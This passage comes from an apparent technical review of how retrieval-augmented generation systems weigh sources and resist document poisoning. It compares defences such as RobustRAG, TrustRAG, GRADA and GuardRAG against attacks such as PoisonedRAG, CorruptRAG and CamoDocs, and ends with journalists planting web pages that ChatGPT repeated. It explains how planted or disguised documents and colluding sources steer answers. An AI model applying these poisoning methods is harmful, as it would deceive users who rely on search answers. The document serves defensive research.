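| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source information, direct answer | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
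| No source information, reasoning first | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| One vote per passage | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Low-credibility publishers removed | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Credibility added to ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Notes in prompt, direct answer | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Notes in prompt, reasoning first | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

Adding notes to the prompt raised the score by 0.3 to 4.5 points compared with the same kind of prompt without them. Adding credibility to the ranking lowered the score by 3 to 6 points compared with a direct answer. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible publishers don't always have the most relevant evidence, and that a single number leaves out much of what a written description contains.

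Voting's accuracy of 82.9% overstates how well it worked, because 82% of the claims were false and a system that always answered "no" would do about as well. The low macro-F1 suggests that voting answered "no" almost every time.

The gains from notes also depend on their quality. When Media Bias/Fact Check had no entry for a publisher, notes that a language model wrote from search results brought no clear improvement. People are not a dependable substitute either, since the annotators rated as trustworthy 69.8% of the misleading sources that the website had flagged as unreliable.

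Asking the generator to assess the retrieved documents without outside information may help even less. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which gpt-oss-20b judged the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting its answers. This raised its score on a set of questions about common misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Text supplied by the user

Users often give a RAG system information themselves, by pasting in an article or mentioning something they have read, and publisher ratings don't cover this source. *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when such text conflicts with the retrieved documents.

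Researchers took Wikipedia passages that answered a question and made a second version of each with a wrong answer. They put one version in the prompt as retrieved text and the other in the user's message. All six models gave wrong answers more often when the false version came from the user, up to three times as often. Correct text also had more influence when it came from the user, so the models seemed to favor the user's text whether or not it was right. These were older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but the bias also appeared in Llama 3 8B.

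This gives a manipulator another way to influence the answer. Suppose a seller of caffeine tablets persuades customers to paste its article into a chatbot and ask whether it is accurate. The article then doesn't have to rank highly in a search, and it enters the prompt in the place that influences these models most. Systems should therefore apply the same checks for common origins to pasted text as to retrieved pages.

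Li and colleagues had the models choose the more credible passage before answering. Even with the sources labelled, the models chose correctly only 49% to 59% of the time, close to guessing. When given the right passage, they answered 88% to 94% of questions correctly, so the difficulty was choosing between the passages. Fine-tuning reduced the bias when the wrong answers were easy to spot, but not enough when they were plausible.

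An outside check worked better. Software found sentences that contradicted each other, broke them into single facts and looked these up on Google, then indicated to the generator which passage seemed more credible. Each conflict requires extra searches and model calls. The searches can also return the same repeated pages that caused the problem, so the check depends on how well the system counts the pages' origins.

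### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

A system can also estimate how reliable its sources are by comparing what they say across many questions. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this with a method called RA-RAG. Before the system goes into use, it scores every source:

1. The system prepares a set of checking questions about facts in the collection.
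2. It answers each question separately from each source's documents. If a source has nothing relevant, or the answer doesn't match its documents, the system records "I don't know".
3. It groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a vote, with every source counting equally at first.
4. It scores each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
5. It turns the scores into voting weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

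If there are N sources and a source matches the winning answer on a share w of the questions it answers, its weight is:

weight = N × w − 1

A source that matches no more often than a random pick among N different answers would get a weight of zero. When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable until it has answers from four of them. It then takes a weighted vote among those four answers.

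In one example from the paper, the question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would start. Three of six sources have no answer. Two say November 2018 and one says November 2017, which is correct:

| Answer | Estimated reliability | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 0.26 and 0.32 | 0.56 and 0.92 | 1.48 |
| November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 | 4.34 |

An equal vote picks the wrong date by two to one, but the weighted vote picks the right one by a wide margin.

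Hwang and colleagues tested the method with nine simulated sources. Good sources gave true information 90% of the time and bad ones only 10%. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B on one set of factual questions:

| Bad sources among nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal vote | RA-RAG | Vote using true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
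| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Cross-checking worked even when seven of nine sources were bad, probably because their errors were not coordinated. When a bad source was wrong, it gave a random one of nine wrong answers, so two that were wrong about the same question agreed only one time in nine. The good sources all gave the same correct answer, so even a few of them could win many votes.

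The method's reliability estimates were also close to the true values for real people's statements. For two politicians whose claims a fact-checking website had judged, it estimated 0.18 and 0.54, against true values of 0.17 and 0.61. For an account that posts breaking news, it estimated 0.66, against a true value of 0.74. The method correctly judged 93% to 95% of the politicians' claims, which had been widely covered, but only 80% of the account's posts, because fewer sources had covered such recent news. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that claims on specialised topics are harder to judge because there are fewer references.

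With 1,000 sources, choosing only a few for each question cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine. Accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### How colluding sources raise one another's scores

The scores depend on agreement, so sources that agree because they cooperate can make each other look reliable. Suppose sources A and B answer all ten checking questions correctly. Sources C, D and E, which belong to one campaign, answer six correctly and give the same false answers to the other four.

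| | A and B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| First vote on the four disputed questions | 2 votes | 3 votes |
| Answers that match the winning ones | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| New weight of each source | 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2 | 5 × 1 − 1 = 4 |
| Second vote on the disputed questions | 4 | 12 |

The campaign wins the first vote narrowly and the second by three to one. Repeating the process only confirms the mistake, because each round scores the honest sources against the false answers. Innocent copying can have the same effect. If several news sites reprint the same press releases, the copies will seem to confirm one another.

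Grouping the sources by origin first would prevent this. The campaign would then have one vote against two, its false answers would lose, and its score would fall to 0.6. But grouping whole publishers is harder than grouping pages, because two sites with the same owner may still report independently on some subjects.

A more patient campaign could answer all ten checking questions correctly and lie only about its own product. All five sources would then have perfect scores, and the campaign would win the vote about the product 12 to 8. Dong and colleagues' method of detecting copying had the same weakness against falsifiers who were accurate about everything except their target. A good record also offers no protection when a reliable source's account is hacked. Hwang and colleagues mention this risk because their system updates its scores only periodically.

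### Scoring sources on specific claims

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose scoring pages separately for each question, in a way meant to make accuracy the best strategy for publishers. The reward is a place in the summary. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), works as follows:

1. The system splits the retrieved pages at random into two halves, and a model drafts a summary of each half.
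2. It breaks each draft into single claims, and uses them to judge the pages in the other half. A page's author therefore can't choose the claims on which the system judges it.
3. A model records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
4. The system scores the pages, drops those below a threshold and writes the answer from the rest.

The score compares two pages at a time:

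score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims

The subtraction removes agreement that doesn't depend on what a claim says. Two pages that contradict every claim always agree on the same claim, but their stances also match on any two different claims, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two accurate pages also always agree on the same claim, but if half the claims are true and half are false, their stances on two different claims match only about half the time, so they score about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

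Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest reporting gives a page its highest expected score. In their main test, each question had four reliable pages, one correct but very short page, one page with a plausible wrong answer, and one page with hidden instructions to the model. TTS raised accuracy from 25.1% to 72.3% on one set of questions and from 15.6% to 77.1% on another. Keeping only claims that most pages supported gave an accuracy of about 38% on both sets.

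The reliable pages in this test were close paraphrases of one reference answer, so the method gave its best scores to pages that shared an origin and happened to be right. The test also included a coordinated group of four pages that contradicted every claim. These scored near zero, but the subtraction is designed to catch blanket contradiction. A campaign that repeats the same specific falsehoods breaks the theory's assumption that pages don't copy one another.

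For example, suppose four campaign pages and two independent pages take opposite stances on every claim, and each side supports half of the claims. Two pages on the same side score about 0.5, and two on opposite sides score about −0.5. Each campaign page therefore averages 0.1 against the other five pages, and each independent page averages −0.3. At Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.06, the system would drop both independent pages and keep all four campaign pages. Treating the campaign pages as one would lower their score to −0.5 but raise the independent pages only to 0, which is still below the threshold. TTS therefore needs pages from more than a few separate origins.

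It also costs about $0.07 per question with seven pages, even with a small model. Jiang and colleagues suggest running it on a sample of questions and using the results to build a reputation for each source. This would lower the cost, but any mistakes the method made about copies would carry over into the reputations.

### Telling a model to ignore repetition

If outside scoring takes too many resources or is too easy to manipulate, the designer can try to change how the generator responds to copies. The easiest way is to give it an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice of answer.

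The instruction moved models back towards the more credible source. As it should, it had more effect when one account repeated itself than when two accounts agreed. But in most cases it did not restore the preference the models had shown before the researchers added the copy.

### Training on inputs with and without copies

Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to give the same answer with and without repetition. They started with two copies of the model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that learns from it through a small set of added parameters.

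Each training example has two versions. The plain version shows two conflicting tables with their sources, and the repeated version shows one of the tables twice. The student learns by reducing this loss:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing repeats. The second term penalises the student if a copy moves its answer away from the teacher's answer without the copy.

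Suppose the teacher gives the government's claim a 70% probability on the plain version. The student also gives it 70% there, but only 40% when the rival claim appears twice. The divergence is zero on the plain version and about 0.18 on the repeated version, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.18, or roughly 0.15. The student can reduce the loss to zero by giving the claim 70% on the repeated version too. Because the target comes from the original model, training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it preserves that model's existing preferences.

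The researchers trained on 1,500 pairs of tables attributed to newspapers and private individuals. After that they trained for another 200 steps on the first term alone, to protect the original preferences further. They tested the result on different entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as the sources, and added a prompt to consider credibility. These are the average results over seven training runs, in percentage points:

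| Sources in conflict | Shift caused by repetition, before / after | Preference for government without repetition, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Government and no named source | 45.9 / 9.6 | 29.6 / 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 / 7.2 | 3.4 / 9.1 |

When the rival claim had no named source, repetition bias fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the rival claim came from social media, the bias fell by 78.3% and the preference for the government grew. The training worked on kinds of sources it had not included, which suggests that the model learned something general about repeated tables.

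It is less certain that the model learned to discount repeated claims, because both training and testing used exact copies of short tables and the model only had to choose between two answers. A manipulation campaign would vary its wording, and simple deduplication already removes exact copies. The method would be much more useful if it also worked on paraphrases, and a designer could try this by putting paraphrases in the repeated version of each training example.

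### Established, new and marginal sources

Weighting by source tends to favour established institutions. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture them and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official view. Credibility also depends on the subject. Models generally rank newspapers above individuals, but they cite a 1951 study in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

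In the caffeine example, weighting sources by their publisher's reputation would favor a misleading source. UC Irvine is a respected university and its press release described a real experiment, so almost any rating would give it a high weight. The release is misleading as a summary of the evidence only because later experiments failed to find the effect, and a score for the publisher cannot reflect that. A designer could partly correct for this by also weighting the kind of evidence, such as a replication or a review.

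New sources have no record. Under RA-RAG's formula, a site that has answered one checking question and matched the winning answer gets the same perfect score as a site that has matched on all of a hundred. Giving new sources a low starting weight shuts out a specialist who has just begun publishing, while a high one lets a manipulator abandon a discredited site and open another. TTS does not need a record, but it gives lower scores to pages that address fewer claims, so a short page with one important finding may miss the threshold.

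### False labels

If a label increases a page's influence, manipulators have a reason to forge it. Schuster and colleagues found that models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, but a manipulator can invent circulation figures and buy followers. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) told three models who had written each document. This changed the quality of the models' source attribution by 3% to 18%, and could bias them towards documents labelled as written by people, a label that a manipulator can just as easily put on generated text.

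The system should therefore write the labels itself, using information that a page's author can't easily change, such as the domain the crawler fetched it from. It should also remove or clearly separate any claims on a page about its own authority. Even a correct domain name is weak evidence of the page's reliability if someone has bought an old newspaper's domain to publish advertising.

### New models and real agreement

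Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, and the designer must repeat the training and the tests whenever the system moves to another model. Instructions are easier to transfer, but their effects vary between models, as the Qwen results show. Scores calculated outside the generator can still be used with a new model, although it may respond differently to the notes or rankings built from them.

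A model that discounts repetition may also discount real agreement. Schuster and colleagues' training narrowed the difference between the model's responses to two social media accounts in separate tables and to the same two accounts in the heading of one table. The original models had given very little extra weight to two accounts in one table, so the trained model may now undervalue separate accounts that really agree. For the caffeine question, the model could treat Aust and Stahl's replication as a repeat of Perry's.

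Before using a trained model, a designer should test for this with two sets of questions. In the first set, the extra documents copy an earlier one, and in the second, they report new experiments. The model's answers should stay the same in the first set and move towards the added evidence in the second. If they stay the same in both, the model has learned to ignore additional documents, which would make it harder to manipulate but also harder to correct.

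## Attack tests of filtering, clustering and voting

Schuster and colleagues did not test their trained model against an adversary. In an attack test, researchers choose questions with known answers, pick a wrong answer for each, plant documents that support it, and measure how often the system gives that answer, which is the attack success rate. They also need to measure accuracy without planted documents, because a system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero.

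### Five planted texts per question

Most of these tests build on the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which was tried on 100 questions from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, Natural Questions (NQ, which contains Google searches) and MS MARCO (which contains Bing searches). The collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each question, GPT-4 invented a wrong answer, and the researchers planted five short texts that stated it. Each text began with the question itself, so the retriever ranked it highly.

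The system passed the top five texts to the generator. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from NQ, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Before the attack, PaLM 2 had answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

These rates describe an extreme case. The attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five, so nearly all the text given to the generator came from the attacker. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five texts. Later tests plant one to ten texts per question and use different models, so rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

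### Voting on separate answers

If the generator answers separately from each document or small group of documents, a planted document can't affect the other answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a voting defence called RobustRAG.

Suppose a user asks how much caffeine a brand of tablet contains. The correct answer is 100 mg, and a competitor has planted pages that say 50 mg. The system retrieves five documents and takes a majority vote:

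| Documents | Votes for 100 mg | Votes for 50 mg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three genuine, two planted | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| Two genuine, three planted | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
| Two genuine, three planted, with the planted pages merged first | 2 | 1 | Correct |
| The same, but with the two genuine pages merged as well | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Merging the planted pages lets the genuine pages win a vote they would otherwise lose. It also frees two places, and if genuine pages fill them, the vote becomes 4 to 1. The last row shows the risk of a false merge. If two laboratories tested the tablet separately, the system has discarded a real majority.

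Voting without merging can go wrong even when nobody is attacking. In the caffeine and memory example, the four articles about the Borota experiment would outvote Perry by 4 to 1. Weighting the votes by source reliability doesn't solve this if copied sources have raised one another's scores.

RobustRAG's guarantee follows from counting. If an attacker can plant at most *p* documents, the system looks at the genuine documents that would still be in the top-k after the attack. The answer is certain to survive if:

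votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > p

With two planted pages among five, three genuine ones remain. If all three give the dose as 100 mg, the lead is 3 and the guarantee holds. If one of them omits the dose, the lead drops to 2 and the guarantee fails. With three planted pages the lead can't exceed 2, so no guarantee is possible. Unlike the other defences in this section, this one offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the planted pages contain and holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

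Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. With ten answers, a word had to appear in at least two, so one planted passage couldn't introduce a word. The threshold dropped when fewer documents yielded an answer, and with five answers a single appearance was enough.

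Xiang and colleagues ran tests with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. They could guarantee a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions. For questions with short written answers, they could guarantee only 26% to 38%, although the attacks they ran succeeded on no more than 15% of questions. The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are planted.

The keyword version needs one model call per document and one more for the final answer, or eleven calls for ten documents. The calls are short and can run at the same time. On a 7-billion-parameter model, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. A larger drawback is that no call includes more than one document, which makes it hard for the system to answer questions that combine facts from several pages. Putting three passages in each group recovered a 7-point loss of accuracy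 in one test, but also left fewer votes and weakened the guarantee.

### Checking documents against the model's own knowledge

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses two stages. The first divides the retrieved documents into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a cluster if its embeddings are suspiciously close together. A check on shared wording is meant to spare clusters that contain only one planted document, since removing them would also remove genuine documents. In the second stage, the model writes out information relevant to the question without using the retrieved text, compares it with the remaining documents, discards conflicting information, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

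The researchers planted one PoisonedRAG text per question and tested several defences on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows attack success, then accuracy with no attack:

| Defence | HotpotQA | NQ | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% / 78% | 51% / 69% | 43% / 82% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 27% / 54% | 9% / 57% | 9% / 72% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 54% / 74% | 40% / 66% | 44% / 79% |
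| TrustRAG, both stages | 13% / 78% | 11% / 69% | 12% / 82% |
| Model without documents | – / 57% | – / 70% | – / 70% |

RobustRAG had slightly lower attack success than TrustRAG on NQ and MS MARCO, but it lost 10 to 12 points of ordinary accuracy on those datasets and 24 points on HotpotQA, where it did worse than the model with no documents.

Nearly all of TrustRAG's protection, which appears to have no downside, came from the second stage. Clustering did little because one document doesn't form a cluster. The second stage works when the model can already answer the question, and on NQ this model was as accurate without documents as with them. For a question about last week's news or a company's own files, the model would have nothing to compare the documents with.

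### Agreement as a sign of truth

A planted document has to resemble the question in order to be retrieved, but it may not resemble the genuine documents much. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, use this difference to rerank results. Their system retrieves ten documents and links each pair with a weight:

link = similarity of the two documents − α × (similarity of each to the question, added together)

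Negative links count as zero, and α sets how heavily the system penalises documents that echo the question. The system then ranks documents much as Google's original PageRank ranked web pages, so a document scores highly if it has strong links to other high-scoring documents. The system passes the top five to the generator, which runs only once.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo and one planted document, attack success fell from 55.7% to 3% on NQ and from 46.5% to 8.5% on MS MARCO. Without the penalty for echoing the question, the lowest rates were 13.5% on NQ and 16.5% on MS MARCO, and attack success on HotpotQA fell by only about 10 points.

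Zheng and colleagues planted only one document because five had given the attacker a 100% success rate. They justify this by assuming that an earlier step has already clustered and merged the copies. The assumption does a lot of work, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose genuine documents have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, planted ones have 0.9, and a planted and a genuine document have 0.3. Leaving out the penalty, each document's links add up to:

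| Documents retrieved | Links of each planted document | Links of each genuine document |
|---|---|---|
| One planted, nine genuine | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 8 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 5.1 |
| Four planted, six genuine | 3 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.5 | 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2 |

A single planted document ranks last, but four planted documents take the top four places even though genuine documents outnumber them. Zheng and colleagues retrieve twice as many documents as they need so that planted ones won't be the majority, but a minority of planted documents could still outrank the genuine ones if they are similar enough to each other.

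### Agreement as a sign of coordination

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, start from the opposite idea. Across 900 attacked questions, they found that planted documents were closer to one another than to the genuine documents in 896 cases. Their defence looks for such groups and deletes them:

1. The system retrieves ten documents instead of five. If two have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.
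2. It measures how far each document is from its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and finds the largest gap between them. The middle of that gap becomes the threshold for grouping documents. If the threshold would be unusually loose, the system groups nothing.
3. It scores every group of three or more documents and deletes the one with the highest score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) × compactness

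One test question asked what the footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted in 1992. The correct answer is the world's best goalkeeper, but five planted texts gave "defender" instead. Each planted text was within 0.37 of its nearest neighbour, while every other document was at least 0.61 from its own. The threshold was 0.49, so the system grouped the planted texts together and deleted them.

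Jiao and colleagues tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Llama 2. They planted five texts per question. The table shows averages over the six models, with attack success first and accuracy under attack second:

| Attack | HotpotQA | NQ | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 4.0% / 87.5% | 0.8% / 88.0% | 8.0% / 85.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, tuned to the retriever | 6.0% / 89.0% | 5.7% / 89.5% | 16.2% / 79.7% |
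| PoisonCraft | 2.2% / 94.7% | 4.5% / 95.7% | 2.7% / 94.8% |

Without a defence, the ordinary PoisonedRAG texts succeeded on 23% to 40% of questions with GPT-4o and 77% to 87% with the larger Llama 2. With RobustRAG, they still succeeded on 30% to 37% of questions with GPT-4o, which is no consistent improvement. This is expected when half the documents are planted.

Some of the attack success rates may be too high. These tests count an attack as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response mentions it only to reject it. In one PoisonCraft test, GPT-5's responses contained the right answer on 99% of questions and the attacker's on 13%, so at least 12% contained both.

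In a test with three planted texts, retrieving ten documents instead of five without filtering lowered attack success only from 76% to 74%. Filtering five documents lowered it to 8%, but accuracy was only 60% because so few documents remained. With ten documents and filtering, attack success was 3% and accuracy was 86%. GuardRAG makes no extra model calls and used about 408 tokens per question, compared with 1,476 for RobustRAG.

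Jiao and colleagues also attacked their own defence. Splitting the five texts into two differently worded groups barely helped the attacker, who succeeded 6% of the time. When the attacker could see the defence's output and choose the five least clustered texts out of fifteen, the success rate rose to 23% and accuracy fell to 64%. That success rate is far above the figures in the table, though still far below the 77% without a defence.

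### When each assumption fails

GRADA and GuardRAG would treat the same caffeine results in opposite ways. The four articles about the Borota experiment resemble one another and the question. GRADA would probably rank them at the top and might drop Perry's paper. GuardRAG could well delete all four and leave Perry's paper as the only evidence. Both outcomes would be wrong, because the Borota experiment and Perry's paper should each count once.

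Treating agreement as truth fails whenever many similar documents make the false claim. It also works against correct documents in the minority, such as a failed replication or a recent correction, because few others resemble them yet.

Jiao and colleagues themselves warn that treating tight agreement as a sign of coordination fails when honest documents are closely related. With no attack, accuracy was 90%. It stayed there when they added near-identical copies of correct passages, because the duplicate check removed the copies, but fell to 72% when they added honest paraphrases instead. The paraphrases passed the duplicate check and formed a compact group that looked just like an attack, and the system deleted more than a third of the genuine documents.

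In one case, GuardRAG deleted the genuine documents along with the planted ones. The question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted texts placed it in Montgomery County and four genuine ones placed it in Lehigh County. All nine were similar enough to form one group, which GuardRAG deleted, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answered correctly, presumably from memory, but a user checking the answer would have found nothing to support it.

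*SeCon-RAG* (2025) has a similar weakness. It clusters the whole collection and removes documents too close to the centre of their cluster, so it might also remove typical, accurate pages on popular subjects.

Small attacks are also a problem because GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three documents, so one or two planted pages get through. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested CorruptRAG against TrustRAG on HotpotQA. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with one text but only 8.3% of the time with ten, because the ten formed a cluster.

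Clustering is therefore weaker against attackers who plant few texts. Voting is weaker when they plant many, but small attacks can also defeat it. In the same study, one CorruptRAG text beat RobustRAG on 50.5% of HotpotQA questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The system used only five documents, and many of them probably didn't contain the answer, so the planted text faced few opposing votes.

Merging a suspicious group into one document, as Liu and colleagues propose for documents with a common origin, would be less drastic than deleting it. The system would still have one document representing a group of honest paraphrases. But it would also keep one for a campaign, so it would need enough independent evidence to outweigh the false documents that remained. Jiao and colleagues didn't test merging.

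### Two systems named RAGuard

Two unrelated defences share the name RAGuard, and neither relies on clustering.

The RAGuard system published in October 2025 (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*) retrieves extra documents and splits each into two halves. It then measures each half's perplexity, which is high when the wording is hard for a language model to predict. It removes a document if either half has unusually high perplexity, if the halves differ too much in perplexity, or if the document is suspiciously similar to the question. It sets these limits from a random sample of the collection, so it needs no examples of attacks.

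These checks suit attacks that attach the question or a string of strange words to a false statement. A fluent article written for a campaign would probably pass the perplexity checks. Cheng and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy, but the proof assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of the documents it receives are genuine. The proof also multiplies the three checks' miss rates, which is valid only if the checks miss texts independently of one another, and the two perplexity checks are likely to miss the same well-written texts.

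The RAGuard of July 2026 looks at what each document does to the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, first train the retriever to rank false rewrites of genuine passages lower. The system then answers the question with all the documents and again with each one left out. It removes the document with the highest score:

score = change in the answer + 0.5 × fall in the model's uncertainty

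The defence makes six model calls to find the suspicious document among five. No attack succeeded in any completed test on NQ, with up to 30% of the data poisoned.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because Kumar and colleagues wrote the false passages themselves and did not test the PoisonedRAG attack. Plain keyword search with no defence also had an attack success rate of zero when the poisoned share was below 30%, and about 1% when it reached 30%.

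Leaving out one document at a time also works poorly when sources repeat each other. If four articles report the Borota result, removing any one of them leaves three, and the answer hardly changes. Removing Perry's paper, the only opposing evidence, might make the model more certain. The paper would then get the highest score, and the system would delete it.

Kumar and colleagues exclude attempts to manipulate opinion because their method needs a question with one right answer. The other tests in this section have the same limit, so they reveal little about documents that are true but one-sided. Fact checks also miss such documents.

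### Documents written to avoid detection

Jung and colleagues show how much the earlier results depended on attack documents containing wording very close to the user's question. They built a simple filter that removes any document with such wording. It cut the success rates of three attacks (PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and one that plants instructions to the model) to below 12% on every dataset and model they tried. Accuracy without an attack fell by less than 1 point on HotpotQA and NQ and by about 3 points on MS MARCO. A defence that has beaten only attacks of this kind may therefore do little more than a text search could.

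Their own attack, CamoDocs, leaves the question out of the planted documents and hides false claims in ordinary text, so the documents look less alike. They planted ten documents per HotpotQA question and tested seven defences, including RobustRAG and TrustRAG. Average attack success was 61.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models that newer ones have since replaced.

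The defences included in these averages performed very differently. TrustRAG limited attack success to 23.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while attacks succeeded at least 70% of the time against several other defences. HotpotQA was also the dataset where the disguise worked best. On MS MARCO, with three open-weight models, CamoDocs averaged about 25% attack success, compared with 43% to 45% for PoisonedRAG.

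There is a geometric reason why disguise has a price. For any set of planted documents, Jung and colleagues show that:

average squared distance to the question = average squared distance to the documents' own centre + squared distance from that centre to the question

Spreading documents out to avoid forming a cluster increases the first term on the right. Unless their centre moves closer to the question, the documents end up further from it on average, and the retriever ranks them lower. A defence that forces an attacker to spread documents out therefore helps somewhat even when it detects nothing, as long as there are genuine documents to take the higher places.

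### The cost in usefulness

TrustRAG resisted the disguised documents best, but Jung and colleagues found that it could remove most of the evidence when there was no attack. They compared HotpotQA with NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned in training. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with documents, no defence | 29.1% | 49.1% |
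| Accuracy without documents | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG, no attack | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Genuine documents removed by TrustRAG, no attack | 91% | 13% |
| Success of CamoDocs against TrustRAG | 23.3% | 29.1% |

On NeoQA, a system using TrustRAG did little better than a model with no documents. NeoQA's 1,440 articles follow only 12 invented storylines, so TrustRAG may well have treated honest reports of one event as a coordinated group. Changing the clustering threshold didn't help, and accuracy never rose above 12.6% across ten settings.

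Invented news is a severe test, but similar conditions occur in real use. Models know little about recent events or a company's internal files, and honest documents on both often repeat one another. The damage from deleting honest evidence is harder to see on HotpotQA because a model can still answer many of the questions from memory.

A designer choosing a filter should therefore test it without an attack, using questions the model can't answer without retrieved documents and a collection that includes several honest rewordings of the same documents. Logging how many documents the filter removes for each question also helps. In the Macungie case, the answer was correct, and only such a log would have shown that the filter had left no evidence for it.

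## Observations of AI search products in use

People who test ChatGPT or Google's AI search see only the question, the answer and any links. Their tests still show that an ordinary web page can influence the answers of products that millions of people use. The clearest cases involve questions that almost no other source covers.

### One page about hot dogs

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. It ranked Germain first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The tools sometimes added that the page might be a joke. According to Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT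 Into Saying Things About People*, Germain then added "this is not satire" to the article, which seemed to stop the caveats.

Claude did not repeat the claim, but nobody outside Anthropic can say why. It may never have retrieved the page, or it may have retrieved the page and treated it as unreliable. A designer therefore would not know which part of the system to copy.

The test was easy because its topic was a data void, with Germain's page as the only evidence. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on the topic, so the page had no rivals to outrank.

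A second journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. By then Germain's claim also appeared in several blog posts and in the BBC article, which said it was false. Germain thinks this extra coverage probably explains the result. If so, an article debunking the claim helped the chatbot keep repeating it. A system that counts sources should therefore count only those that assert a claim, not those that merely mention it.

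Companies use the same method for profit. Germain told Scientific American that in one study, about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a post on a company's own blog that ranked the company first. Google's AI results for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew on press releases from paid distribution services.

### A made-up concept and two other topics

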